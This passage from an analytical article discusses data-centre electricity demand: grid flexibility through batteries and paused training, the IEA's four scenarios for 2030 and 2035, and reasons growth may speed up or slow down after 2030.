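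Operators can postpone training, send users' requests to another region, or run on batteries. Covering a 400 MW cut for four hours would take 1.6 GWh of storage. The Tennessee project mentioned earlier has 150 MW of batteries, which can supply as much power as its 150 MW grid connection for a time. Spencer and Singh expect data centres' longer-duration batteries to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to between 20 and 25 GW in 2030, including 10 to 12 GW in the United States.

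Without batteries, the main cost of a pause is idle equipment. If the campus cost $45 billion and lasted five years, leaving half of its average load unused for 100 hours would waste about $41 million. That is under 0.1% of the campus's cost, and probably worth paying to connect several years earlier.

Flexibility doesn't solve every grid problem. If a line is overloaded for thousands of hours a year, a data centre would have to run at reduced power much of the time. A heatwave can also last for days, far longer than most batteries can supply power. And an operator that promises its customers uninterrupted service can postpone less work than one that mainly trains models.

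### The IEA's high and low cases

The IEA combines these influences in four cases. The Base Case is its central projection. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster, and manufacturers and governments gradually remove the bottlenecks. The Headwinds Case has slower adoption, weaker investment and more local obstacles. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI matches the Base Case, but companies use smaller and more efficient models and move some computing onto users' own devices.

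| Case | Use in 2030 | Compared with Base | Use in 2035 | Compared with Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | +7% | 1,637 TWh | +37% |
| Base | 945 TWh | | 1,193 TWh | |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | −8% | 1,013 TWh | −15% |
| Headwinds | 833 TWh | −12% | 942 TWh | −21% |

The range for 2030 is narrow, especially on the high side. The Lift-Off Case in the IEA's 2025 report had use tripling between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. A year later the IEA had cut that figure by roughly a fifth because of physical limits on construction. *The IEA Weighs in* describes this as the only significant revision to the forecasts. The Headwinds figure is almost the same as the Base Case delayed by one year.

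If the 32% of respondents who expect AI's demand to be "much higher" than forecast mean all data centres in 2030, they expect more than the IEA's highest case, the Lift-Off Case from April. Electricity use would also exceed that case, reaching 1,060 TWh, if it kept growing at 2025's rate of 17% a year. The November *Outlook* figure of roughly 1,000 TWh is already close to the Lift-Off Case, though it may reflect rounding or a difference in what the IEA measured.

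The IEA's highest case, Lift-Off, is probably too low to serve as an upper limit. All four IEA cases assume that equipment runs at 48% of capacity in 2030, and raising that by a little over three percentage points would lift the Base Case to the Lift-Off total. Berkeley Lab's central projection for the United States in 2030 is also 223 TWh above the IEA's, more than three times the global gap between the Base and Lift-Off cases.

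Supply limits make very fast growth before 2030 unlikely, but they don't rule out a total of 1,100 or 1,200 TWh. The total could be that high if servers are busier, construction is faster, or the starting figure was too low.

### Why growth could be faster after 2030

Most of the waits end around 2030. Memory factories begun in 2026 should open in 2028. A turbine ordered in 2026 should arrive in about 2031, and a power line started that year should be ready between 2030 and 2032. Connections that take five to ten years would be ready between 2031 and 2036. If companies still want more electricity than they can get, they will then be able to use much more.

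In the IEA's Base Case, by contrast, growth in data centres' electricity use slows from about 14% a year before 2030 to less than 5% a year afterwards. Data centres would add 460 TWh between 2025 and 2030 but only 248 TWh in the following five years, even though the main obstacles would be disappearing by then. Even in the Lift-Off Case, growth slows from 16% a year to 10%.

A lack of data may be part of the explanation. The shipment projections behind the IEA's model cover only about five years, and the IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory. Spencer and Singh acknowledge that growth after 2030 could be surprisingly fast, given how quickly AI's abilities and use are increasing.

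Growth could also be slower. Once chips are plentiful, better efficiency will start to save electricity instead of just allowing more work. By then, investors may have decided that AI earns too little to justify another round of construction. In the Headwinds Case, data centres use 942 TWh in 2035, a level the Base Case reaches in 2030.
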